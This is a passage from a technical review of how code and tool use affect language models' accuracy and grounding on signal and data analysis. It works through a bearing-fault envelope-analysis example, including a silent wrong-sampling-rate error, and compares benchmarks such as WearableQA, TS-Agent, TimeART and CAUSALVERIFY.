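Bearings are a good test of the loop because the physics predicts which frequency to look for. In a ball bearing, a ring of balls rolls between an inner and an outer metal track, known as races. If the outer race has a pit in it, each passing ball strikes the pit and makes the metal ring briefly. Di Maggio (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance MCP*, gives the standard formula for the number of strikes per second:

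$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2}\, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$$

Here n is the number of balls, f_r the number of shaft turns per second, d the diameter of a ball, D the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and φ the angle at which the balls press on the races. For a pit in the inner race, the minus sign becomes a plus.

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, uses a recording with 12,000 samples per second and a window of 4,096 samples. The shaft turns at 1,796 revolutions per minute, or 29.93 per second, and the calculated fault frequencies are 107.3 Hz for the outer race and 162.1 Hz for the inner. The formulas for these two frequencies add up to the number of balls times the shaft's revolutions per second. Here the sum is 269.4, which is nine times 29.93, so the bearing must have nine balls.

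Kim's software made the measurements in advance and put them in the prompt. The run below illustrates how a model could do the same analysis through tool calls.

The strike rate is hard to see in an ordinary spectrum, because the metal rings at thousands of hertz and most of the power is there. In Kim's recording, 99.2% of it lies above 1,500 Hz. Engineers therefore use envelope analysis, which discards the fast ringing and keeps the rise and fall in its strength. The code filters the signal to a band where the metal rings, giving x_f, and computes

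$$e(t) = \sqrt{x_f(t)^2 + H\{x_f(t)\}^2}$$

H is the Hilbert transform, which shifts every wave by a quarter of a cycle. For a steady wave A·cos(ωt), the shifted copy is A·sin(ωt), so the fast oscillation cancels out and the formula gives A. For a bearing that rings after every strike, e(t) rises and falls once per strike, so its spectrum has a peak at the strike rate.

A model could work through the loop like this:

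1. It asks for the recording's details. The tool returns a sampling rate of 12,000 and a shaft speed of 1,796 revolutions per minute.
2. It passes the speed and the bearing's dimensions to a calculator, which returns 107.3 Hz for the outer race and 162.1 Hz for the inner.
3. It requests a filter from 2,800 to 5,100 Hz, and then the envelope. *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (2015) arrived at this band for data from the same test rig, using a measure of where the signal is most impulsive.
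4. It subtracts the envelope's average level and requests a spectrum. The strongest peak is at 108.4 Hz.
5. One peak could be a coincidence, so it looks for another at twice the frequency, and the tool returns 213.9 Hz.
6. It answers that the recording is consistent with a fault in the outer race.

The tool returns 108.4 rather than 107.3 because of the bins. The window lasts 0.341 seconds, so neighbouring bins are 2.93 Hz apart. In that time the balls strike the pit 36.6 times, and the nearest whole bin is 37:

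$$37 \times \frac{12{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 108.4 \text{ Hz}$$

The gap of 1.1 Hz is less than half a bin. Real peaks also differ slightly from the frequency the formula gives, because the balls slide as well as roll and the shaft's speed varies. For this reason, *Identification of fault frequency variation in the envelope spectrum* (2024) searches a range around the calculated frequency and takes the highest point. Someone must also choose the width of that range.

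### The same code with the wrong sampling rate

Suppose the model's only mistake is passing 48,000 as the sampling rate when it requests the spectrum. This would be easy to do, because the recordings come from Case Western Reserve University's *Download a Data File* page, where some tests of the same bearing position have 12,000 samples per second and others have 48,000.

The Fourier transform itself doesn't use the sampling rate. It finds the peak in bin 37 as before, and the rate matters only when the code converts the bin to hertz:

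$$37 \times \frac{48{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 433.6 \text{ Hz}$$

The tool returns the same wrong result every time and raises no error, because it cannot determine the sensor's sampling rate from the 4,096 numbers.

The wrong result also looks plausible. The fourth harmonic of the 107.3 Hz outer-race frequency is 429.2 Hz, and the false peak is within one bin of it, since the bins now appear to be 11.7 Hz apart. Machine faults often produce harmonics, so a model could write that the bearing shows "a strong fourth harmonic of the outer-race fault", and an engineer skimming the report might accept it. The second peak would move to 855.5 Hz, close to the eighth harmonic, and seem to confirm the diagnosis.

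The diagnosis is still correct here despite the mistake, but it might not be if the pit were in the inner race. The true peak would then be in bin 55, at 161.1 Hz, and the wrong rate would place it at 644.5 Hz. That is closer to the sixth harmonic of the outer-race frequency (643.8 Hz) than to the fourth harmonic of the inner-race frequency (648.4 Hz), so a model that chose the nearest match would wrongly locate the fault in the outer race.

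A careful analyst could still catch the error. A bearing that produces a fourth harmonic would normally also produce a peak at 107.3 Hz, and here there would be none. The log from step 1 also shows 12,000, so a critic that compared the two calls would see the conflict. TS-Agent's gate might miss the error, because it checks whether the log supports the required facts, and a peak at a multiple of the fault frequency could appear to support them.

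The claim "the strongest peak is at 433.6 Hz" is grounded but wrong, like the earlier heart rate of 150 bpm, but this time the model made the mistake, not the tool. If the model had no source for the argument 48,000, it fabricated that value, even though it reported the tool's output faithfully.

### What the code settles and what the model still decides

The code settles the arithmetic. Given these samples and settings, the peak is in bin 37, and no amount of persuasive writing will move it. The model, or whoever set up the tools, decides the rest:

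| Decision | In the example | What another choice would do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The sensor at the drive end of the motor | Each file also contains a trace from the fan end, near a different bearing |
| Units | 29.93 turns per second | Entering 1,796 as hertz puts the fault frequency at 6,438 Hz |
| Sampling rate | 12,000 per second | 48,000 moves the peak to 433.6 Hz |
| Window | 4,096 samples | 512 samples would put the peak at 117.2 Hz |
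| Filter band | 2,800 to 5,100 Hz | A band without the ringing may lose the peak |
| Threshold | How far a peak must rise above the background | Too low a threshold makes healthy bearings look damaged |
| Method | Envelope spectrum | An ordinary spectrum may hide the strike rate |
| Meaning | A fault in the outer race | Another fault may produce a peak in the same place |

These decisions also affect one another. If the model had passed 48,000 to the filter as well, a request for 2,800 to 5,100 Hz would have selected 700 to 1,275 Hz. In Kim's recording, the whole range from 500 to 1,500 Hz contains 0.6% of the power, so the peak might have vanished.

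Some mistakes are easy to notice. A recording with 12,000 samples per second cannot represent frequencies above 6,000 Hz, so a fault frequency of 6,438 Hz should stop the analysis. In the solar-panel run, the error message contained the information the agent needed to correct its call. Other mistakes produce no error message. *nnAudio 2* (2026), a paper on an audio-processing library, describes a function that turns spectra back into sound. When given frequency spacings for which its formula does not hold, the function runs without a warning and returns output that has a plausible shape but is largely meaningless.

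Models have so far been tested more on obvious failures than on silent ones. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), an agent supervised a fixed script that fits a value to measured spectra. The agent could accept the script's result, adjust the fitting criteria within limits, or report no value. In every case that needed the agent's help, the script had failed to return a value. The paper acknowledges that this leaves open whether the agent would notice a fit that finished normally but made no physical sense.

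Engineers can take some of these decisions away from the model. In *HEARTS*, by Li and colleagues, models write their own analysis code. One model wrote a Fourier function that took the sampling rate as an argument, so it then had to supply the rate itself. The prompts in *EMRB* state the rate for each radio recording, but the model must still copy it into its code. According to Glama's *Predictive Maintenance MCP Server* page, the envelope tool in Di Maggio's bearing toolkit reads the rate from data stored with the signal, so the model can't pass 48,000 by mistake. The tool also returns an error if the filter band is impossible for that rate, and it includes the band and rate in its output so a reader can check them. But if the person who loaded the file recorded the wrong rate, every analysis will use that wrong rate.

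*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) uses a completely fixed pipeline. It sets the transform at 4,096 points and runs the filter and envelope steps before the language model receives any input. The model then receives the finished measurements, charts and a preliminary diagnosis from a statistical classifier, which it can overrule. It therefore can't pass a wrong sampling rate, but it also can't request a longer window when the standard one is too short.

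However the tools are arranged, the model must still decide what a measurement means. The 2015 paper on bearing spectra describes a pattern for ball faults that includes peaks at 107.68 and 108.16 Hz. Both would fall in bin 37, where the outer-race fault appeared. Di Maggio's toolkit had the same difficulty with 44 recordings from the Case Western collection that an earlier study had graded as clearly diagnosable. Glama reports that the toolkit found spectral evidence for the true fault and at least one other in all 44. The toolkit lists the candidates and leaves the choice to the engineer, but a model asked for a single diagnosis has to pick one.

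## How much more accurate are answers when code does the measuring?

Letting a language model run code usually makes its answers about recorded data more accurate, but the gain ranges from about two percentage points to more than fifty. The gain tends to be largest when a question needs a calculation that the model can't do reliably in text. But few experiments change only the access to code. Many also change the number of attempts, the training or the model itself, which can make code look more useful than it is.

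### The same model with and without Python

The largest comparison that holds the model fixed is *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asked 4,084 questions about the records of 200 people who wore fitness trackers. Each record has one line per day for up to 500 days, with measures such as steps, resting heart rate and hours of sleep. Every question has ten options, so guessing would score 10%.

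About two thirds of the questions are data questions, which need a calculation, such as finding the two measures that rise and fall together most closely. The rest are health questions about what the measurements imply, such as how to describe someone's step count in a summary of metabolic risk. A deterministic program computed the correct answers from each person's record.

GPT-5.4 answered the questions with the record in several formats, and then with the original text and access to Python:

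| Input to GPT-5.4 | All (%) | Data (%) | Health (%) | One measure (%) | Several measures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line of text per day | 51.2 | 45.0 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 45.7 |
| Comma-separated table | 51.5 | 46.2 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 45.6 |
| Table with summary statistics | 51.9 | 46.7 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 45.5 |
| One plot per measure, no text | 36.6 | 25.9 | 58.2 | 32.1 | 39.8 |
| Text and Python | 71.3 | 72.9 | 68.1 | 63.8 | 76.5 |

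Python raised the overall score by 20.1 points, or about 820 more correct answers. More than nine tenths of these were to data questions. Changing the text format made almost no difference, and replacing the text with plots made the results much worse. When GPT-5.4 had Python and could also choose among the text formats and plots, it scored 69.7%, slightly less than with Python and plain text.

The gain was also far larger on questions about several measures (30.8 points) than on questions about one (4.7 points). The arithmetic may explain much of this. To find the most closely related pair, the answer program computes a correlation for each pair, with one measure shifted by up to three days in either direction. In its usual form, the correlation at a shift of ℓ days is

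$$r(\ell) = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)(y_{t+\ell} - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t (y_{t+\ell} - \bar y)^2}}$$

where x and y are the two measures and the bars mark their averages. The result is near 1 if the measures rise and fall together, near −1 if one rises as the other falls, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Comparing ten pairs over 28 days at all seven shifts takes more than 1,800 multiplications for the top line alone. That is a few lines of Python, but a very long calculation to write out in text. Without code, GPT-5.4 got 15.3% of these questions right.

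Accuracy on health questions rose by only 4.6 points. Code can calculate that someone averaged 6,200 steps a day, but the model still has to interpret that number.

### A stronger reader can match a weaker one with code

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.9% on the same questions with no tools, slightly above GPT-5.4 with Python. It got 75.4% of the data questions right, so reading numbers as text can work better than it did for GPT-5.4. Most other models did much worse, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 60.2% and GPT-4o at 34.7%.

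The gain from code therefore depends on which model the researchers test. Lee and colleagues gave Python only to GPT-5.4, so their results don't show how much Gemini would have gained. Gemini already scored 94.4% at counting how often a measure left its normal range, so it had little room to improve there. It scored only 35.9% on questions about how long a measure took to return to normal. No model scored above 41.5% on those questions, so they may be hard partly because models have to guess exactly how the answer program defines recovery, which Python would not solve.

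Models that read the data as text may also get some answers right without relying much on the data. Lee and colleagues looked at questions about how strongly two measures are related. Anyone could guess that some pairs, such as steps and calories burned in activity, are strongly linked, but for others, such as resting heart rate and stress, the model has to check the person's data. The researchers kept only strongly related pairs in both groups, so the groups differed in how easy the link was to guess.

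| Model, without tools | Guessable pairs (%) | Other pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 36.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 94.2 |

The first group had 102 questions and the second only 29. The published percentages appear to be midpoints of confidence intervals, which lie closer to 50% than the raw scores do. If so, GPT-5.4's 15.0% corresponds to 3 correct answers out of 29, about what guessing would give, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question in both groups correctly. GPT-5.4 was probably relying on general information about steps and calories.

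Models still needed the data to do well on the benchmark as a whole. When Lee and colleagues removed all the daily measurements, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 60.2% to 17.3%. Earlier versions of the questions were easier to guess because the same few obvious pairs were often the answer, so the team revised them.

### An early case: PHIA

The accuracy gap between answering in text and answering with code used to be wider. *Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) introduced PHIA, an agent that writes Python and searches the web. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026, but the main experiments use Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which is now several generations old.

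The team generated 4,000 questions, such as "What was my average daily steps during the last seven days?", from templates that also produced the code to answer each one. They tested the systems on four synthetic users. Gemini answered 22% correctly when it read the data as a text table, 74% when it wrote code in a single step, and 84% when it ran as the full agent. GPT-4 scored 53.6% when it read the data as text with a prompt designed for wearable data.

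The 52-point gain from one-step code was measured with strict marking. If the true average was 2.54, an answer of 2.53 counted as wrong. A model that estimates from text can come close and get no credit, while a correct line of code gives the exact answer. The result shows that Gemini 1.0 Ultra could not calculate precisely in text, but it does not show that the 78% of its answers marked wrong were far off.

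Both systems could write code, so the last ten points came from the agent's other features. On a separate set of open-ended questions, 39.5% of the one-step system's responses that used code contained a code error, compared with 19.2% of PHIA's. PHIA could also read an error message and try again, but it recovered in only 11.4% of cases.

A later study from the same Google group found a similar effect. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, built a data-analysis agent that plans its analysis before writing code. They checked its code with 173 tests written by experts. The agent passed 75.5% on its first attempt and 79.0% after up to five rounds of correction, while the base Gemini model, which also wrote code, passed 58.4%. The way a system organizes its work can therefore add 17 points or more. If only the system with tools gets a planner and a chance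 to correct itself, the resulting improvement will look like an effect of the tools.

### TS-Agent against its own model

This problem affects TS-Agent, the system with an evidence log, a critic and a final gate. Liu and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks and gave the same questions to its underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, with the time series as text. TimeSeriesExam and a benchmark of basic features ask about properties such as trend and seasonality. The other two, TSandLang and MMTS-Bench, require more reasoning.

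| Task | GPT-4o-mini reading text | GPT-4o-mini in TS-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing patterns (TimeSeriesExam) | 35 | 71 |
| Judging similarity (TimeSeriesExam) | 51 | 57 |
| Judging causality (TimeSeriesExam) | 36 | 55 |
| Trend (basic features) | 98 | 98 |
| Seasonality (basic features) | 17 | 58 |
| Anomalies (basic features) | 31 | 87 |
| Fixed correlation (basic features) | 77 | 53 |
| Questions about one series (TSandLang) | 61.6 | 80.5 |
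| Questions about two series (TSandLang) | 44.1 | 57.3 |
| Average (MMTS-Bench) | 43 | 60 |

The basic-feature scores are F1 scores, and the rest are percentages of correct answers. The largest gains were on anomalies and seasonality, for which TS-Agent has dedicated detectors. Scores on trend questions did not improve because the model could already answer almost all of them from text.

On fixed correlation, where the model has to recognize a constant relationship between two series, the agent did much worse than the same model reading text. Correlation is easy to compute, and the agent has tools for comparing series, so a lack of tools can't fully explain the drop. The model may have chosen the wrong tool or misread the tool's output, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

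The gain on one-series questions, like the one about the coffee shop, is also hard to attribute to measurement. GPT-4 scored well above TS-Agent's 80.5% on these questions without seeing the series. If general knowledge is enough to answer most of them, more careful reasoning could raise the score even if the measurements added nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested their system without the critic or the final check, but they never removed the tools while keeping the loop. The table therefore compares a single response from text with a system that has tools, repeated attempts, a critic and a final check, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the tools. It's reasonable to believe that the anomaly detector produced most of the gain on anomalies, but the experiment doesn't measure its share.

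### Tools and training in TimeART

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeART*, come closer to isolating the effect of tools. Their system gives a model 21 tools, from simple averages to a neural network that forecasts future values. They trained Qwen3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to use the tools and compared it with the same model without this training and with simpler ways of choosing a tool.

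TimeMQA and MTBench are benchmarks of questions about time series, and MTBench also includes related news or weather reports. The table shows the average accuracy on each benchmark and the average forecasting error (lower is better) on MTBench. The figures in the first row are averages of the published results for individual tasks.

| Who chooses the tools | TimeMQA (%) | MTBench reasoning (%) | Forecasting error |
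|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: untrained model, no tools | 35.0 | 42.0 | 2.93 |
| Random choice | 28.4 | 35.2 | 3.09 |
| Fixed rule for each type of question | 38.7 | 46.5 | 1.93 |
| Untrained model | 40.3 | 43.8 | 2.15 |
| Untrained model with worked examples | 41.2 | 51.6 | 1.86 |
| Trained model | 57.1 | 59.9 | 1.33 |

Giving the untrained model tools raised its accuracy by only 5.3 points on TimeMQA and 1.9 on MTBench reasoning. Training added another 15.9 and 8.3 points over the best untrained version. Comparing the trained system with the original model would therefore make the tools look several times more useful than they were without training. Forecasting improved more from tool access alone, probably because one of the tools is a specialized forecasting model.

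Choosing tools at random was worse than having none. A fixed rule that sent forecasting questions to the forecaster, trend questions to the trend classifier, and so on, beat the untrained model's own choices on two of the three measures. For a small model, choosing a tool can evidently be a bigger obstacle than not having one. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of tools from five to all 21, the untrained model's TimeMQA score fell from 43.5% to 40.3%, while the trained model's rose from 48.5% to 57.1%.

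Larger models gained more without special training. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the tools and a few worked examples, its average on MTBench reasoning rose from 46.5% to 59.5%, about level with the small trained model. GPT-4o rose from 46.8% to 57.6%, and GPT-5.2 reached 60.1%. The tools may not explain all of this improvement, because the worked examples also had an effect. Gemini's average also includes a jump from 63.4% to 89.7% on one set of finance questions based partly on news articles, and the tools analyse only numbers.

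On TimeMQA, too, the much larger Qwen3-max gained more from tools than Qwen3 8B did. This seems to conflict with the *WearableQA* result, where a strong model without code matched a weaker model with it. But a stronger model may both read more from the text, which leaves less for code to add, and be better at choosing tools and interpreting their output. Which effect is larger probably depends on how hard the calculation is.

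### Heart traces and audio

*WearableQA* and PHIA use daily summaries, and TS-Agent and TimeART mostly use general statistics. Two other systems run signal-processing code on raw waveforms, but their experiments provide less evidence of what the code contributes.

In *ECG-Agent*, Chung, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained language models of four sizes to converse about a heart trace (ECG). The models can call a neural network that classifies the trace, a standard software package that measures its waves and intervals, and, for single-lead traces, a tool that highlights the part the classification was based on. The researchers compared these models with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with PULSE and GEM, two models built to read ECGs directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each reply for accuracy from 1 to 5.

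The scores below are averages over twelve-lead traces and two kinds of single-lead trace:

| System | Replies to questions that call for a tool | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 | 4.25 |
| PULSE | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| GEM | 1.91 | 1.75 |
| ECG-Agent, 1 billion parameters | 3.65 | 3.71 |
| ECG-Agent, 32 billion parameters | 3.70 | 3.78 |

The agents lead PULSE and GEM by at least as much on replies that need no tool as on replies that do, so most of that lead can't be evidence that tools help. Chung and colleagues note that PULSE was trained on single questions and does poorly in longer conversations, while the agents were trained on 80% of the dialogue set that also supplied the test.

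The comparison with Gemini is more informative. Gemini gave better replies than ECG-Agent when no tool was needed, but much worse ones when the question called for a classification or measurement. The smallest agent also did almost as well as one with 32 times as many parameters, as one would expect if the tools did most of the difficult analysis. But no version of ECG-Agent had the same training but no tools, so we don't know how much the tools contributed.

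The audio system is even harder to interpret. *Multi-Source Evidence Fusion for Audio Question Answering* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes a system that combines 25 acoustic tools, two models that listen to the recording, and a text-only model that weighs the evidence. On 1,000 questions about speech, music and everyday sounds, the system scored 76.9%, compared with 74.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and 66.4% for Qwen3-Omni, one of the two listening models.

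When the final stage was replayed without Qwen3-Omni, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 72.3%. Without the other listening model, it fell to 73.4%. The study did not test the system without its acoustic tools, so it does not isolate what the tools add.

There is only indirect evidence of how measuring with code affects accuracy. In 85 of the 1,000 questions, evidence from the tools led the system to an answer that neither listening model had chosen. Olev and Alumäe treat this as a sign that the tools provide an independent check, but they don't say how many of the 85 changes were correct, so the changes could have raised or lowered accuracy.

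A language model also rated how useful each tool had been. It gave the highest scores to asking Qwen3-Omni further questions and transcribing speech, both of which use neural networks. It judged spectrum measurements irrelevant in 68% of the cases that used them, and measurements of loudness changes irrelevant in 59%. Nobody checked these ratings against human judgments, but they suggest that much of the classical signal processing had little to do with the questions.

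### Other reasons the tool side can win

A model may improve simply because it does more work before answering. In *WearableQA*, GPT-5.4 scored 33.5% when it had to name an option immediately and 51.2% when it could reason first. That 17.7-point gain required no code and is nearly as large as the later 20-point gain from Python. The text-only model in the Python comparison also reasoned step by step, so it didn't have that disadvantage. But it gave only one response, while an agent can usually look at a result and try again, and some of the 20 points may come from those extra attempts.

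Answer keys produced by code can also give code an advantage. Lee and colleagues accepted a relationship between two measures only if its absolute correlation was at least 0.5 and its sign was the same in both halves of the period. In questions that compare several options, the winner also had to lead the runner-up by at least 0.15. These rules make the answers more reliable, but they also select questions for which a short program finds a clear answer. The benchmark therefore leaves out the many ambiguous cases found in real records.

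The gain is still real, because when someone asks for an average, the computed average is the right answer. But the result applies to questions with a computable answer, and the gain varies even among those. Python helped much less with the health questions, although a program also produced their answer keys.

A more serious problem arises if the answer key and the model's tool share a mistake. If both use a peak detector that counts every heartbeat twice, the doubled rate will be scored as correct and the true rate as wrong. ECG-Agent partly avoids this because its measurement tool is a different program from the one that supplied the reference measurements, and cardiologists supplied the diagnoses.

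These accuracy scores don't measure how often a model hallucinates, because a model can make something up and still answer correctly, or answer wrongly without making anything up. In TimeART, two people checked the tool calls in 200 of the trained model's runs without seeing the correct answers. Of the runs that ended in a right answer, 91.2% used the tools entirely correctly, and the other 8.8% contained at least one mistake.

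Liu and colleagues say that TS-Agent reduces hallucination, but they measured accuracy and the number of steps, not unsupported claims. Experts rated PHIA better than the one-step system at avoiding hallucination, but both systems wrote code, so the ratings are evidence for PHIA's agent approach rather than for using code instead of text. ECG-Agent's replies matched the preceding tool output in 85% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the type of trace. The systems without tools have no comparable score, so this figure can't show whether tools reduced unsupported claims.

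### What a clean comparison needs

To measure the effect of code alone, an experiment should run one model, with the same training and the same examples, in at least four ways:

| Version | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Text, one response | The starting point |
| Text, with the same loop, critic and budget of tokens as the tool version | The effect of extra work |
| The same loop, with tool outputs from a different recording | The effect of seeing measurements, whatever they are |
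| The same loop, with working tools | The effect of correct measurements |

The difference between the second and fourth versions is the best estimate of what the tools add. The third version checks for the problem seen in the anomaly tests on Qwen, where frequency summaries from the wrong record still produced about half the gain. Wrong outputs can also mislead a model, so the third version should not be the only baseline.

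The correct answers should come from a source other than the code under test. Researchers could generate signals with a known frequency or use a second sensor, such as a chest strap that measures heart rate during a test of a watch. Some questions should need no calculation, and others should have no known formula, because a benchmark of only averages and correlations would overstate the benefit of code. The experiment should also include models that read the data poorly and models that read it well, because GPT-5.4's gain may not carry over to a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

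Each reply needs two scores, one for whether the final answer is correct and one for the share of its claims supported by the recording or tool output. The text-only versions need the second score too, because a model without tools can still support a claim by quoting readings from the recording. Having tools also doesn't prevent a model from adding claims it never measured.

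## Does tool use reduce unsupported claims outside signal analysis?

Tools usually lower error rates in other fields too, but most of the evidence concerns wrong answers, not unsupported ones. It also mixes tools that compute something from data the model already has, such as a Python interpreter, with tools that retrieve text other people wrote, such as a search engine. Models make different mistakes with each, and the results for computation apply to signal analysis better than the results for search.

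### How often models guess without tools

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a factual recall test called AA-Omniscience that lets models decline to answer. The firm reports the share of questions a model did not get right on which the model guessed instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published by the firm in November 2026, gives this share as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A tool could therefore prevent much more guessing in some leading models than in others.

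A model can have a low rate without knowing much if it declines to answer almost every question it would get wrong. In slightly older standings on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, at 1%. Mythos 5.1, by contrast, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without tools, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, according to Anthropic.

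OpenAI also publishes a "hallucination rate" for short factual questions, but defines it as wrong answers divided by all questions. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results without web access for SimpleQA, a set of such questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, and the last one uses Artificial Analysis's definition.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Guessed when not right (%) |
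|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 89 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99 |

The two small models answered about the same share of questions correctly, but the newer one gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined half the questions. Neither model had a tool, so a newer model can guess less without one.

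### Code in mathematics

The idea of having language models write code to do calculations dates from 2022. In program-aided reasoning and Program of Thoughts, a model wrote a short program for a word problem and an interpreter ran it to get the answer. Toolformer (2023) trained a model to select when to call a calculator, a search engine or another tool. Models now often write code, read its output and continue reasoning within a single response.

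Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, report scores for one seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with and without code on five sets of competition problems:

| Problems | Without code (%) | With code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.0 | 78.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 45.2 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.1 | 25.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.0 | 18.8 |
| OlymMATH | 3.4 | 18.4 |
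| Average | 27.3 | 40.2 |

Today's best models score far higher, so only the differences matter here. The gain was small on MATH500, which the model could mostly solve in text, and between 13 and 18 points on the harder sets. In a separate comparison, code helped considerably with algebra, number theory and combinatorics but hardly at all with geometry. Bai and colleagues explain that geometry problems depend more on setting up the right construction than on calculating precisely. If the construction is wrong, running the calculation in code will not fix it.

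Longer reasoning in text can also do better than code. Bai and colleagues trained their own seven-billion-parameter model to use code, and it averaged 34.4% on the three hardest sets with responses of about 1,700 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which ran no code, averaged 44.7% with about 13,800 tokens. The two models had different training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using code. Code did make the responses much shorter, which leaves less text for a reader to check.

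### When the code runs and the answer is wrong

Bai and colleagues then looked at 960 of their model's responses to 60 AIME problems. They argue that code that runs may be more likely to mislead a model than code that fails. An error message makes the model reconsider, while a number that looks valid can end the reasoning too early. Converted from percentages to approximate counts, their results are:

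| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every script ran | 209 | 221 | 49% |
| At least one script failed | 136 | 394 | 26% |

The counts neither establish nor refute the argument. Answers were right almost twice as often when every script ran, but hard problems probably cause both broken scripts and wrong answers. Bai and colleagues attribute all 221 wrong answers in the top row to flawed code that misled the model, though the table shows only that the code ran. The model could have misread a correct output. More than a third of the wrong answers came with no error message, so a check for crashes alone would miss them.

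A correct answer may not rest on working code. In about 119 of the 345 correct responses, the last script failed to run, so the model must have got those answers from an earlier script or from its own reasoning in text.

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, measured silent failures in data analysis. Their tasks ask how much one thing affects another, such as how much a policy changed wages. Seven models each received 100 synthetic datasets with a research question and a description of the data, and had one attempt at writing code to estimate the effect. The benchmark's own program computed a reference estimate from the same data. If β_m is the model's estimate and β_c the reference, the model passed when

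$$\frac{|\beta_m - \beta_c|}{|\beta_c|} \le 0.5$$

This test is generous, since any estimate from 1.0 to 3.0 passes when the reference is 2.0. Of the 700 attempts, 426 ran without an error, and 66 of those (15.5%) failed the test. Forty gave an estimate outside the allowed range and 26 gave no usable estimate. When Zhang and colleagues allowed a deviation of only 10%, the failure rate rose to 27.2%.

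The average failure rate combines very different results from individual models. Kimi accounted for 35 of the 66 failures, although only 45 of its scripts ran. Without Kimi, the failure rate falls to about 8%, and Claude Sonnet's was 2%. The average also depends on what counts as the right answer. The researchers changed their scoring three times after collecting most of the outputs, for example by comparing estimates with the reference program's result instead of the effect they had planted in the data. The failure rate fell from 56.1% under the first method to 15.5% under the last, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

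The wording of an answer gave little indication of whether the analysis was correct. The text stated the true direction of the effect in 67.8% of the correct analyses and 60.0% of the incorrect ones, as measured by a simple keyword score. Agreement between models isn't a reliable check either. In an early version of the benchmark, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, because both had run a standard statistical function on a reduced range of the data.

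Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of analysis matters. Nine models committed to a design, including which groups to compare and which variables to use, before receiving any data. They recovered both the reference estimate and its margin of error in 15.0% of runs with their own designs, and in 51.5% with the reference design and its detailed conventions. Most of the remaining failures were probably scripts that didn't run, because among the cases where both versions ran, the success rate rose from 35.9% with the models' own designs to 98.5% with the reference design.

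Some of that improvement may come from familiarity, since Claude models helped build the reference designs and the two Claude models in the test did best with them. Without those two, the overall rate still rose from 9.3% to 39.4%, but on the two newest tasks the whole gain came from the Claude models.

Like the bearing peak at 433.6 Hz, a wrong estimate from working code is grounded, so it isn't a hallucination.

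### Scoring the tool call and the reply separately

*Time Series Augmented Generation for Financial Applications* (Kolonin, Glushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes TSAG, a test of models that answer questions about cryptocurrency trading by calling tools. The test scores the tool call separately from the reply. For each of 100 questions, the model has to choose a function and fill in arguments such as the currency, exchange and time period. The functions return prepared answers instead of calculating them, so bad market data or a faulty tool can't affect the result.

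A call counts as correct only if the function and every argument match the expected call exactly. A small language model, Qwen2 7B, then compares the reply with an expected reply and scores it separately for accuracy and hallucination. All three scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Correct call | Answer accuracy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
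| Qwen2 (7B) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 (3.2B) | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

GPT-4o made every tool call correctly and received the prepared answer each time, yet its accuracy score was only 0.65. Because it hallucinated so little, it may have lost points for omissions or different wording rather than for invented numbers. The model that judged the replies was also one of the models tested, and it gave its own replies the highest accuracy score.

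Models that made worse tool calls had higher hallucination scores, but the scoring method partly guarantees this because it measures how far a reply departs from the expected text. Suppose a user asks for the correlation between two currencies, but the model requests the correlation between two exchanges. Even if the model reports the returned number faithfully, its hallucination score rises. The claim "the two exchanges have a correlation of 0.9" would be grounded by this report's definition, even though it doesn't answer the question.

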